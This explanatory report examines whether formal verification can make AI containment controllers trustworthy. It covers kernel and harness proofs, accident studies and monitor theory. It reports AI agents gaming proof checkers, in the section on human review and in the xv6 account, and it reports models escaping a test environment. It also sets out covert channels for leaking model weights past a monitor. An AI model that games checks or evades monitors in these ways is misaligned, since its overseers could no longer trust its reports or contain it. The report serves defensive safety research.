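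Kaashoek and Zeldovich also proved a property close to containment. They added a sandbox to xv6 that blocks six of the requests a program can make to the kernel, and gave a machine-checked proof that no program inside it, even a hostile one, can change files except those it received already open. The guarantee does not limit replication, because a program in the sandbox can still start copies of itself.

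The proof also depends on the model of the hardware. To check the model, the researchers ran 77 tests on an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor, and found 35 discrepancies. Many were harmless, but one forced them to change the model and the proofs, because the model assumed that a disk carries out requests in order and the emulator's disk did not. They also found a bug in the official RISC-V model. The final model still assumes that memory behaves in a more orderly way than the RISC-V standard requires, so the theorem may not hold on every RISC-V chip.

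### Keeping the xv6 proof up to date

Kaashoek and Zeldovich used agents to update the proof for 26 new versions of the kernel's source code. Changing one line can shift addresses throughout the machine code and break proofs everywhere, and repairing them by hand would be tedious. The agents needed a median of 35 minutes and two instructions per update. Checking the whole proof takes another 81 minutes on a 24-core machine.

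Most of these changes did not affect the specification. The slowest update took 12.2 hours because programmers had added a new check, which meant changing the specification too. The researchers describe specification changes as the slowest part of the whole project, since one change can affect many files and they often discovered problems one at a time. None of the updates was clearly comparable to seL4's reply capabilities, so these results don't show that the effort fell from a person-year to 35 minutes. Still, a controller's operators could reasonably expect to re-prove a small bug fix on the same day.

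The agents were good at finishing proofs but bad at deciding what to prove. Without guidance, they described the file system in terms of individual disk blocks, and the proofs became unmanageable until the researchers made them use concepts such as files and directories. Some agents spent days producing theorems that brought them no closer to the goal. One hit a bug without recognising it, and got past it by changing the kernel and adding an unproved assumption.

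Near the end, the researchers found a worse problem. The theorem about surviving power cuts assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, which made the result worthless. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers had not read that far. They found out when they asked an agent to file away the notes on finished work, and it replied that this part was not finished. The checker had accepted the proof because it was valid. Someone still has to read the theorem and the definitions behind it. For the final theorem, those definitions run to about 4,600 lines, excluding the official processor model, which is more than two-thirds the length of the kernel.

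### Other measurements from 2026

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify about 76,000 lines of security software in SPARK, the restricted language that Praxis used. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes how AI translated a textbook's statements from one proof language to another and proved the translations faithful. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes small language models trained on seL4's existing proofs and combined with conventional proof tools.

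| Study | What the AI proved | Human effort with AI | Human effort without AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philipp | No run-time errors in one encryption scheme | About 6 hours | About 6 weeks | 20 to 40 times |
| Theorem Labs | 1,276 translated textbook statements | About 15 hours | 2.75 person-years (estimated) | About 350 times |
| He and colleagues | Theorems from seL4 | 79.8% less proof-writing | Experts working alone | About 5 times |

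Philipp's figure comes from a single comparison with a junior developer who built a similar version of the same scheme. The developer took six weeks, or about 240 working hours, which gives the factor of 40. Allowing for review and for preparing the agents' instructions lowers it to 20. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative. The proofs also established less than seL4's. For most modules, they show only that the code won't fail with errors such as overflows, not that it computes the right answer. Some modules still contained defects after every proof had succeeded.

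Theorem Labs, a company, made its own estimate of the human effort it used for comparison. Its AI handled 97 percent of the statements alone, and the 15 hours went into six very hard ones that were holding up the rest. Those hours do not appear to include the time spent building the translation system. The work was also on a textbook, which is a tidier subject than a kernel.

The study by He and colleagues is the most relevant to kernels and found the smallest saving. Their system proved up to 77.6 percent of the theorems in a seL4 test set, while an earlier system had proved 88 of 1,077, or about 8 percent. These theorems came from a finished project, so somebody had already worked out what to prove and built the libraries. But the models were far smaller than those used for the xv6 proof. A fivefold saving is therefore probably too low for current AI, and a 350-fold saving is probably too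 high for real systems. Philipp's range is consistent with the xv6 project, which took between a twentieth and a tenth of seL4's human effort, or less if the researchers took days off.

### Will verification become ordinary?

In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring verification into mainstream software engineering. His main argument is that for most software, bugs have cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, but AI will soon make proofs cheaper. AI is well suited to writing proofs because the checker rejects any invalid one, so a model can make many wrong attempts without doing harm. He also expects people to want proofs more, because they won't be able to review all the code that AI writes. He expects writing specifications to become the hard part, and suspects that culture will soon hold verification back more than technology does.

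To prove something about a C program, an engineer needs a *semantics* for C, a precise mathematical account of what every C program does. The engineer also needs one for the processor, the operating system and the other layers that the program relies on. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod see the lack of these as a large technical obstacle. They argue that computer scientists should have built them over the past fifty years and mostly did not. In places the layers even contradict each other. One part of the GCC compiler assumes that it matters where a memory address came from, while another treats addresses as plain numbers, and no proof can rely on both.

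Each existing semantics took a large group many years to develop. No single company controls a language like C or would gain enough from fixing it to justify the effort, and universities rarely fund work that needs decades of maintenance. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod estimate that major progress would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which is a lot for a research field but little compared with spending on AI.

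The xv6 project supports both sides. The effort needed for proof fell about as sharply as Kleppmann expected. But the project could move quickly because a formal model of RISC-V already existed and because the researchers avoided the problems of C by working on machine code. They made mistakes in the models of memory and devices that they had to write themselves, and only tests against other implementations revealed them. AI can help to write such models, as Katsura and colleagues showed with specifications for Android's hypervisor. But it cannot prove that a model matches a chip, so engineers still depend on testing to check this.

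More specialists are coming to agree with Kleppmann. Donaldson worked mainly on formal methods for twelve years, then switched to automated testing because proofs did not scale. He now thinks the AI models of late 2025 were a step change, and has recently started Keystone, a project to build verified software for running large language models.

Kleppmann is probably right about small, self-contained programs on processors with good formal models, such as a simple controller on an Arm or RISC-V processor. The machines that run large AI systems do not fit that description yet. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod's examples of successful semantics include models of Arm, x86 and RISC-V processors, but none of graphics processors. Their list is only a sample, and Donaldson has worked on the semantics of graphics programming languages. However, a controller's proof would also have to cover the drivers.

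## Do failures come from coding errors or from specification errors?

A proof rules out coding errors, so its value depends on how many dangerous failures those errors cause. Several researchers have sorted past failures by cause, and most attributed more of them to specification errors than to coding errors. However, their samples are skewed. Failures in proved programs are better evidence, because it is usually clear whether the proof covered the part that failed.

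### Studies of spacecraft and factories

In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, Lutz (1993) examined errors that testers had found in the software of the NASA spacecraft Voyager and Galileo. For each of the 209 errors that could have had significant or catastrophic effects, she traced the fault in the program back to the human mistake that caused it, and then to the weakness in the project that had made the mistake likely.

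In about half of these cases, the software had the necessary function but performed it wrongly. The main reason for these apparent coding errors was that people had not recognised or understood what the spacecraft required, and missing requirements played a part in nearly half of those oversights and misunderstandings. A proof that code meets its specification can expose a programmer's misunderstanding only if somebody else writes the specification. A programmer who writes both will put the same mistake into each, and the proof will still succeed.

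Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) found a similar pattern in industry. Its guide to control system failures, *Out of control* (2003), is based on a 1995 analysis. The accidents included crushed workers, gas releases and a listing drilling rig. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004), inadequate specification was the primary cause of 15 of the 34 incidents (44 percent). Changes after commissioning caused seven, design and implementation five, operation and maintenance five, and installation and commissioning two.

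O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, from the book *What Went Wrong?*, describes a typical specification error. A factory's firefighting water supply had an alarm that sounded when the pressure fell, so that staff could switch to another supply. When somebody shut off the water by mistake, the water trapped in the pipe stayed under pressure, so the alarm did not sound. The alarm measured the pressure correctly, but its designers needed it to detect whether water was available.

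In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Nancy Leveson studied five spacecraft losses and mishaps from the 1990s and concluded that almost all software-related aerospace accidents involve flawed requirements or misunderstandings about what the software should do. Her five cases are more mixed. In one, a military satellite ended up in a useless orbit because an engineer entered a wrong constant into a data file. The testers missed the error because they used default values instead of the ones loaded for the flight. A proof of the program would not have covered that file either, just as a proof of the fifty-copy controller would not help if an operator typed 500 into its settings.

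The largest of these collections, Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, covers 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, most of them in aerospace. Prokop judged that 22 (40 percent) happened because the program lacked code for the situation. Only ten (18 percent) were ordinary programming mistakes, and none came from a compiler, operating system or development tool. Prokop calls these judgements subjective. She classes the 1996 explosion of the first Ariane 5 rocket as a programming mistake, because a number overflowed. But Leveson attributes it to errors of specification and design, because the software came from Ariane 4 and was still running a function that the new rocket didn't need.

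### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost Mars Polar Lander during landing in 1999. Nobody knows the cause for certain, but Leveson describes the most likely one. Each of the lander's three legs had a sensor that produced a voltage when the leg touched the ground. The software had to stop the descent engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over.

The sensors also tended to give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent. Engineers knew this and knew that the software should ignore the signal, but the software requirements did not describe it, so the programmers did not allow for it. The software apparently registered the false signals as a landing. When it started using the sensor data at a height of 40 metres, it shut down the engines, and the lander hit the ground at 22 metres per second.

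The programmers could probably have proved that the program met those requirements, and the lander would still have crashed. The requirements did include a rule to protect against a premature touchdown signal, but they left out what might cause one. The accident investigators thought that a designer or reviewer who knew the reason for the rule might have noticed the gap.

Leveson also noticed that the published part of the requirements seemed to avoid saying what the software should *not* do. Industry standards often forbid such negative requirements, although she thinks they are the best way to express most safety rules. A controller's specification would have to include them, because the controller exists to enforce rules like "no more than fifty copies".

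### How the samples are biased

Testers usually check a program against its specification. A coding error makes some tests fail, but a specification error can make a test pass when it shouldn't, because the expected answer is wrong too. Suppose a new program has 90 coding errors and 10 specification errors. If testing removes 81 of the coding errors and only one of the specification errors, nine of each are left. An accident investigator would see equal numbers of both, although the program started with nine times as many coding errors. Lutz's sample has a milder form of this bias, because it consists of errors found late in testing, when the team was putting the parts together.

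Hindsight also inflates the share of specification errors, because after an accident it is easy to think of a requirement that would have prevented it. In 2007, F-22 fighters lost navigation and communications when they crossed the International Date Line. Prokop asks whether there should have been a requirement about the date line, or whether a realistic test would have been a better way to find the problem. HSE chose incidents to show that people could have prevented obvious defects. That suits a safety guide, but it makes the incidents a poor sample for estimating how common each type of error is. Leveson found that several accident reports attributed the accident to software without closely examining how it was developed, so even the official causes may be incomplete.

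These biases are less of a drawback here because engineers would test a controller before using it, so only the faults that survive testing would matter. A more serious problem is that nobody was attacking the spacecraft. A coding error that takes effect only under very rare conditions, like the fault that flew on 24 Shuttle missions, may never cause an accident, but a system that searches for weaknesses might find it quickly. Accident studies therefore probably understate how much coding errors would matter in a controller.

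### Where the faults were in verified software

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. Each program had only one correct output, so if two outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. Over three years they reported more than 325 new bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

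The researchers also found bugs in CompCert, the verified compiler, but only in parts that nobody had proved correct. They found bugs in every other compiler's middle end, which rewrites a program to make it more efficient, but none in CompCert's. They call this result striking in a passage that *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes. The comparison is unusually fair because all the compilers faced the same kind of test.

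Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified research prototypes. Each prototype runs one service on several computers and has a proof that the service gives consistent results. The researchers read the code, tested it with disrupted networks and disks, and checked whether bugs from one system also appeared in the others. They found 16 bugs:

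| System | In the proved protocol | In the specification | In the verification tools | In unproved connecting code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Chapar | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Of the 16 known faults, none were in the proved code, two were in the specifications, and 14 were in the trusted base. Eight months of searching found no protocol bugs, which is impressive because unverified systems of this kind have many. Still, three prototypes are a small sample, and the researchers concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed faults elsewhere in the trusted base.

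The connecting code links the proved part to the network and the disk. In Chapar, this code sent messages by a method that can lose or repeat them, although the algorithm assumed a reliable network, so a repeated message could overwrite newer data with older data. The fifty-copy controller described earlier could fail in a similar way. If one of fifty running copies stops and the network delivers its stop message twice, the controller frees two places instead of one, and fifty-one copies can run.

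Two of the three bugs in the verification tools were worse in principle, because they could make a tool accept an incorrect program as proved. But the connecting code, specifications and supporting tools usually came to only a few hundred lines, a tiny part of the trusted base. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing kit that focuses on these parts and can detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

The categories overlap somewhat. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) gives the example of binary search, a standard way to find an item in a sorted list. People had informally proved it correct for whole numbers of any size, but in many programming languages numbers overflow when they get too large. This mistake can be described as either proving the wrong property or making a false assumption. Likewise, much of the faulty connecting code contained what programmers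 would normally call coding errors, which the proofs did not prevent because they did not cover that code.

### Recent cases

Software that AI agents write and prove still has problems in the same places. Philipp's agents wrote security software in SPARK, including a program for SSH, a standard protocol for secure connections between computers. In SSH, both computers calculate the encryption keys from the same four values in a fixed order, but the agent swapped two of them. Every proof succeeded. The opening exchange with OpenSSH, a widely used SSH program, also succeeded because it does not use those keys, but the first encrypted message failed to decrypt properly.

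The proofs for this program covered only run-time errors, so the order of the values was missing from the specification. Testing the program against a copy of itself would not have revealed the mistake either, because both copies would have calculated the same wrong keys.

Another of Philipp's programs implemented six versions of FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme. The agent used a setting that was correct for the smallest version but wrong for the larger ones. All the proofs succeeded again, and the smallest version passed its tests, but official test cases for the larger versions exposed the fault.

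In April 2026, a test of lean-zip found faults only in code that the proofs did not cover. Ten AI agents had written this file-compression program and proved it correct in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recounts that the tester removed the theorems and documentation, so that an AI model would not know the code was verified, and then had the model attack the program. Sixteen testing programs ran lean-zip 105,823,818 times in about 19 hours, mostly on deliberately malformed files.

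No memory errors were found in lean-zip's verified code, but one was found in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting software that every Lean program relies on. A calculation of how much memory to reserve could overflow, and the fault affected every version of Lean up to that time. The part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which no theorem covered, also had a bug. It used the size recorded in a file without checking it, so a tiny file with an enormous recorded size could crash the program.

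This is good evidence about where the faults were, but weaker evidence that the theorems prevented memory errors, because Lean's design prevents most such errors even in programs with no theorems about them. The main theorem also gives little assurance about malformed files, because it covers only files that lean-zip compressed itself. Taken alone, it would hold for a program that returned its data unchanged.

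A sharper dispute concerns libcrux, a cryptographic library that its makers advertise as formally verified. In November 2025, Filippo Valsorda reported that it produced different keys and signatures from the same input on different machines. The cause was unverified replacement code for processors that lacked a certain instruction. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) accuses the makers of fixing this without a public announcement and calls such marketing "verification theater". It also lists five further defects in libcrux and related libraries. In one of them, a verified function correctly reported an error, but the unverified code around it crashed in response.

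Symbolic Software has a stake in this dispute, since it sells security audits and has written competing cryptographic software. It reports that a maintainer wanted the warning about the first bug attached to the internal component that contained it, and concedes that this was technically accurate. The two sides therefore seem to agree about where that bug was, but they disagree about whether a library should be called verified when its unverified parts can make its output wrong. None of this shows that a proved theorem was false. Symbolic Software's complaint is still fair for somebody choosing a controller, because a controller with a proved core can let something out if the unproved code around that core is faulty.

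### What remains after a proof

Proof removes coding errors from the code it covers, so specification errors make up a larger share of the faults that remain, even though their number stays the same. If proofs had prevented all five of the HSE incidents caused by design and implementation, specification errors would have caused 15 of the remaining 29 incidents (52 percent) instead of 15 of 34 (44 percent).

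The same arithmetic limits how much a proof can improve a controller. The earlier estimate for a 1,000-line filter, using the best defect density in the table, gave it a 2.4 percent chance of containing a dangerous coding error. Assume, purely for illustration, that it also has a 5 percent chance of containing a dangerous specification error. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is

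1 − 0.976 × 0.95 ≈ 7.3 percent

A perfect proof reduces this to 5 percent, still five times the 1 percent that the filter needs. The proof would help far more at an ordinary defect density, where coding errors would be the main problem. Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance of a specification error, so the 1 percent target is hard to support even if the filter's code is fully proved.

Proof could also raise or lower the number of specification errors. Writing rules precisely exposes some of these errors, which is one reason Lutz recommended formal specifications. But a team may test less after a successful proof, and the formal specification is another document that can contain mistakes. The evidence so far does not show which effect is larger.

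Specification errors also undermine redundancy. If three teams build controllers from one faulty specification, all three may allow the same forbidden action. Prokop recommends that backup software have independent requirements and tests. She considers this more useful than running it on a different kind of software platform, since none of the 55 incidents she studied came from the platform.

### Ways to find specification errors

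One way to find specification errors is to run the specification alongside the program and compare the two, as researchers did with Android's hypervisor. In a comment on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, a CompCert developer said that Csmith similarly helps to validate the compiler's formal definition of C. These comparisons can find a wrong rule, but not a danger that neither the program nor the specification covers.

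Engineers can also check a specification by trying to prove that it has a more basic property. Category Labs, which works on the Monad blockchain, tried to prove that every accepted transaction could pay its fee. Monad accepts transactions before the latest account balances are available, so it protects a reserve in each account to cover fees. The original design checked only the sender's reserve, but a transaction could also take money from certain other accounts. The team found this flaw while attempting the proof, before anyone had written the program.

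The team's proof covered a model of the design, but the program differed from the model, and the resulting bug later crashed one computer on the test network. In repeated trials in June 2026, the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 failed to find this bug from the code and an ordinary description of the design. It found the bug after the team gave it a formal specification of the function and explicitly asked for a counterexample, a case where the function breaks the specification. A formal specification can therefore be useful before anyone has a proof. Category Labs found that AI agents sometimes spend days trying to prove a false statement, yet find a counterexample immediately when asked for one.

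Independent test cases catch misreadings of a standard, as they did with FrodoKEM. Testing against somebody else's program catches misreadings of how two parties should interact, as with the swapped SSH values. Both methods check only the cases that somebody runs, and they work only if the tests come from people who did not share the misunderstanding. Philipp warns that an agent that writes both a program and its tests can build the same wrong assumption into both. He suggests that standards bodies publish machine-readable specifications, so that a program that departs from the standard would fail its proof.

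Human review is the main protection against a specification that is precise and consistent but not what anyone needs. It also catches cheating. When one of Philipp's agents could not complete some proofs, it told the checker to assume the missing facts and then reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp banned the practice, but the agent then began excluding pieces of code from proof. Reviewers also miss things, especially in long documents. The xv6 researchers, for example, missed the assumption that the disk reset itself.

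Reviewers also cannot find every missing requirement before the software enters service. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, found that engineers keep discovering requirements for complicated systems such as spacecraft after deployment. If the software controls a self-replicating or self-improving system, they might discover a missing requirement only because the system has escaped.

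A controller's designers would also have less outside help than Philipp had. There is no official standard for containing a self-modifying system, and no equivalent of OpenSSH to test a controller against. The designers would need a separate group to write the test cases from a description of the dangers, without seeing the specification.

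## Can "contained" be written as a rule that software can enforce?

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued that nobody can write a controller that reliably contains a sufficiently general AI, because no program can always tell whether another program will harm people. Their mathematical proof depends heavily on how they define containment.

### From halting to harm

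The proof starts from a result Alan Turing published in the 1930s. Some programs eventually stop, or *halt*, while others run forever. Turing proved that no program can correctly determine in a finite time, for every program and input, whether that program will halt on that input. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

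Alfonseca and colleagues showed that a perfect harm checker would also be a perfect halting checker:

1. Suppose somebody has written Harm(R, D), a program that always answers correctly whether running program R on data D will harm people.
2. Choose any program T and any input I. T only calculates and has no connection to the outside world, so running it harms nobody.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and, if T finishes, carries out an action that harms people.
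4. If T halts on I, HaltHarm harms people. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful action.
5. Running Harm on HaltHarm therefore reveals whether T halts on I. This would work for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible, so nobody can write Harm.

They then define the controller as a program, Control, that lets R run on D if and only if this harms nobody. Anyone who had Control could use it as a harm checker, so nobody can write Control either. They apply the result to a superintelligence by assuming that it can run any program on any data. They claim only that no single method works for all programs, not that every program is unpredictable. They write that approximate methods would, at best, leave an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero.

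The proof is valid, but it is about a controller that allows every harmless program and blocks every harmful one. Containment requires only that the controller block every harmful program. A one-line controller that refuses everything does this. It is useless, but it shows that the theorem does not rule out controllers that block some harmless programs along with all the harmful ones.

A more useful controller could let HaltHarm run T, then refuse the harmful action if HaltHarm ever reaches it. This controller wouldn't need to know in advance whether T will halt, but it would need to recognise the harmful action. That is easy if the action is starting a fifty-first copy, but hard if it is publishing an essay.

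Under this approach, the controller will refuse some harmless actions. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that such restrictions suit a superintelligence. They dismiss formal verification because it works only for restricted programs and inputs, whereas a machine that helps with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need a general-purpose language and data about the whole world. This is a good reason to expect strict containment to make the AI much less useful, but a weaker reason to expect containment to fail, because engineers would be proving facts about the controller, and the AI behind it could be as general as its builders liked.

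Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, also sees fundamental limits to specifying correct behaviour. Young finds that even simplified forms of a program checking its own meaning are NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. A controller that compares each action with a short list of rules does not have to solve that problem.

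### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a program can enforce by monitoring another program and stopping it when it is about to break one. Firewalls and operating system kernels work this way, and so would a controller. A monitor of this kind knows what the system has done so far and what it is about to do. It does not know what the system will do later, or what it would have done in other circumstances. A rule must therefore meet three conditions:

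- It judges each run of the system separately, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right.
- Every violation occurs after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are *safety properties*, which roughly means they require that something bad never happens. "At most fifty copies" is one, because the fifty-first copy breaks the rule as soon as it starts. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file. It allows everything until the program reads one, and then stops the program at the first attempt to send.

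| Rule | Can a monitor enforce it exactly? |
|---|---|
| At most fifty copies run at once | Yes |
| The system sends no messages after reading a private file | Yes |
| The system hands over its logs within ten seconds of a request | No, because the monitor can stop the system but not the clock |
| The system eventually finishes every job it accepts | No, because an unfinished job might still finish later |
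| No private information gets out | No, because this depends on what the system would have done with different information |

Monitors therefore enforce prohibitions well but duties poorly. A controller can prevent a copy from starting, but it cannot make a copy send its logs for inspection. If the inspection matters, the designers have to turn the duty into a prohibition, such as "no new copies until the logs arrive".

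Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, explain why monitoring avoids Turing's result. A checker that must accept or reject a program before it runs can enforce a rule only if some method can always determine, in finite time, whether a program obeys it. No method can do this for a rule that forbids writing to the part of the disk that holds the start-up code, because the forbidden write might come after a calculation that may never end. A monitor can enforce the same rule by checking the address of each write as the program runs.

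Hamlen and colleagues also corrected Schneider's result by showing that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Some rules meet them but cannot be enforced by any monitor. For instance, "never start a program that would halt" forbids a definite event, but recognising that event requires solving the halting problem. The test that a controller applies to each action must therefore be one that a program can finish.

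When a monitor cannot enforce a rule exactly, it may be able to enforce a stricter one. For example, it can keep private information from leaving in a message by forbidding all messages after the system reads a private file. That rule also blocks harmless messages, such as a weather report. Schneider points out that any stricter rule is enough for security, even one that forbids everything. He also shows that several monitors used together enforce all their rules. Engineers could therefore build a controller from several small monitors and prove each one correct separately, which would help with the growing effort that proofs require.

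### A proof that covers every action

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies this approach to AI agents. It proves facts about an agent's harness, the software that carries out the agent's actions, but none about the language model. The proof models the AI as an empty procedure that can return any action the harness accepts, at any time. Specialists call this *havoc* semantics.

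Here is a simplified version of their example. A harness accepts two kinds of action, reading a file and calling a tool. Its operator has allowed the folder "/work/", two tools (a search engine and a calculator) and a maximum of ten steps. The harness handles each action as follows:

- If ten steps have already taken place, it refuses the action. Otherwise it adds 1 to the step count and continues.
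- If the action is to read a file, it checks whether the file's path begins with "/work/". If so, it reads the file and records the path. If not, it does nothing.
- If the action is to call a tool, it checks whether the tool is on the list. If so, it runs the tool and records the name. If not, it does nothing.

The engineer wants to prove that every recorded path begins with "/work/", every recorded tool is on the list, and the step count never exceeds ten. All three are true at the start, when the records are empty and the count is 0. Suppose all three are true before some action. The harness accepts the action only if the count is below ten, so the count is at most ten afterwards. If the action reads a file, the harness records either a path that begins with "/work/" or nothing. If the action calls a tool, the harness records either a listed tool or nothing. All three are therefore still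 true after the action, and so after any sequence of actions.

An AI could name infinitely many paths, but the proof covers them all in just two cases. Like the earlier proof about fifty copies, it holds no matter how the system chooses its actions.

Moon and Varshney's general theorem uses refinement, as the seL4 proofs do. It requires that an abstract model of the harness satisfy the rules for every possible sequence of actions, and that every step of the harness match a step of the model with the same action and a corresponding effect. If both conditions hold, the harness satisfies the rules whatever AI is connected to it.

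Moon and Varshney carried this out for PocketFlow, a harness of about 100 lines, with an interface of four kinds of action. AI models wrote the specifications and proofs, and a program called Dafny checked them in at most 2.5 seconds for each route through the harness. Moon and Varshney believe this is the first proof of its kind for an agent's harness. They also rank it above every other safety method they consider, including sandboxes, because only it gives a guarantee that covers all possible actions. That ranking overlooks seL4, whose proofs also hold for any program running on it.

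The guarantee is strong only if the allowed actions are narrow. Proving that the AI uses only allowed tools proves very little if one of those tools can run any command. Moon and Varshney acknowledge this limitation, which is serious because programming agents are useful largely for their ability to run commands. For such agents, the boundary has to be set at a lower level, around the whole machine on which the commands run. A kernel like seL4 could serve as the base.

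### A rule about nothing

The rules in the example could easily be wrong. If the operator typed "/work" without the final slash, the harness would also allow files in a folder called "/workers". The proof would still succeed, because those paths do begin with "/work".

Moon and Varshney found a less obvious specification error in their own experiment. They gave the AI models a template with places for the files an agent reads and the tools it calls. One of their test agents instead looked up documents, and it was supposed to use only those on an approved list.

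When the AI had access to the agent's code, it detected that documents did not fit the template and left the tool record empty. The rule "every recorded tool is on the list" was then true because no tools were recorded, and nothing limited which documents the agent read. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed three checks that Moon and Varshney had designed to catch bad specifications.

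When the AI could not see the code, it treated each document lookup as a tool call, so the rule did restrict the documents. Hiding the code was meant to stop the AI from writing a specification that just described what the program already did. Here it also prevented a rule that restricted nothing, partly by luck, because the template had a place that could stand in for documents. Moon and Varshney recommend also checking that each rule applies to something that can happen.

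### Effects that bypass the interface

The theorem covers only actions that pass through the harness. To apply it to a running system, Moon and Varshney have to assume *effect exclusivity*, meaning that every effect the AI can have on the outside world goes through the interface in the proof. They list several ways this could be false, including network access left open, operating system bugs and faulty hardware. Schneider described a similar problem in 2000. A rule against sending messages works only if the designers have found every way to send one, including any "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

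This assumption has failed in practice. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that its models had got out of a test environment through a flaw in a third-party service they were allowed to use.

A rule that permits contact with a service treats the service as if it had only its intended effects. If the service has a flaw, the controlled system may be able to cause other effects while every request it makes is still on the permitted list. Each permitted service therefore belongs to the controller's trusted base, and the risk adds up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each service has a 2 percent chance of containing a flaw that would let the system out. With ten such services, and independent flaws, the chance of at least one is

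1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18 percent

This is far above the 1 percent allowed for the simple filter in the earlier calculations, even if the filter is perfect. Moon and Varshney recommend putting a sandbox around the verified harness to limit the damage from anything that bypasses the harness. The sandbox helps only if it does not depend on the same permitted services.

### Timing and shared resources

Information can also get out without any forbidden message. Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes a customer who gives confidential data to somebody else's program and wants to be sure the program won't pass it on. Even with its messages and files blocked, the program could lock and unlock a shared file in a pattern that another program detects by trying to open the file. It could also vary how heavily it uses the processor, which would make other programs run faster or slower.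 Lampson called these *covert channels*, meaning channels that nobody intended for communication.

Suppose a contained system is allowed to send one routine status message a minute. It sends the message in the first half of the minute to signal a 1 and in the second half to signal a 0. Every message the monitor sees is permitted. The timing reveals a secret only if the system would have timed the messages differently had the secret been different, and the monitor never sees that alternative run. The rule "no private information gets out" therefore fails Schneider's first condition.

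The controller can again enforce a stricter rule by holding every message until the end of the minute and sending a blank one if the system has sent nothing. This removes the signal in the timing but delays messages by up to a minute. It doesn't close channels that bypass the controller, such as a processor cache shared by two programs. Moon and Varshney leave timing and other side channels out of their model.

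Whether a slow leak matters depends on what has to be kept in. At one bit a minute, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in 4 hours and 16 minutes. The weights of a model with 27 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, come to 216 billion bits and would take about 410,000 years. At a million bits a second, they would take 60 hours. Designers who only want to stop a model from copying its weights can therefore tolerate slow covert channels, if they measure the speed. This reasoning doesn't apply to an open-weight model, because the weights are already available outside and only the instructions for a copy would have to leak.

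### Harm through permitted outputs

Even if every covert channel were closed, the controller would have to let some answers out for the system to be useful. An answer could persuade its reader to do something harmful, or it could be a bridge design or a computer program with a flaw that its user doesn't notice. A rule about the interface can cover who receives an answer and how long it is, but not whether it will mislead the reader. For this reason, Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their method.

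Nora Ammann's essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) suggests a way to limit the harm an AI could do through its choice of answers. The AI would have to prove both that its answer is correct and that no other answer is. It could then choose only whether to give that answer, so it could convey at most one bit of its own choosing per use. If 1,024 answers were acceptable, its choice among them could convey 10 bits. Ammann suggests that designers could cap the number of bits when uniqueness is too hard to prove.

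This is a clever solution for problems with precise answers, such as finding the cheapest schedule for a set of deliveries. It does not work for advice or essays, which have no single correct version. People can also make errors in the specification, such as forgetting that a bridge must withstand high winds.

In the comments on the essay, one reader asked how anyone could model human psychology conservatively enough to prove that an AI won't exploit it. Another proposed limiting the total bits people receive from the AI, but conceded that nobody knows a safe number. At one bit per use, a thousand uses would amount to about 125 characters of ordinary text. The same reader noted that an AI could send extra information by answering some questions faster than others, which is another covert channel.

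### Can anyone specify harm in the world?

Ammann was defending a more ambitious plan than a list of permitted actions. In a 2024 paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed placing three things between a powerful AI and the world. A *world model* describes mathematically what would happen as a result of the AI's outputs. A *safety specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* checks that each output leads only to acceptable outcomes, according to the world model. Such a controller could enforce rules about the effects of opening a valve, as well as about which valves the AI may open.

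The British research funding agency ARIA based its Safeguarded AI programme on this idea. ARIA originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper" for other AI systems, with numerical safety guarantees like those expected of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

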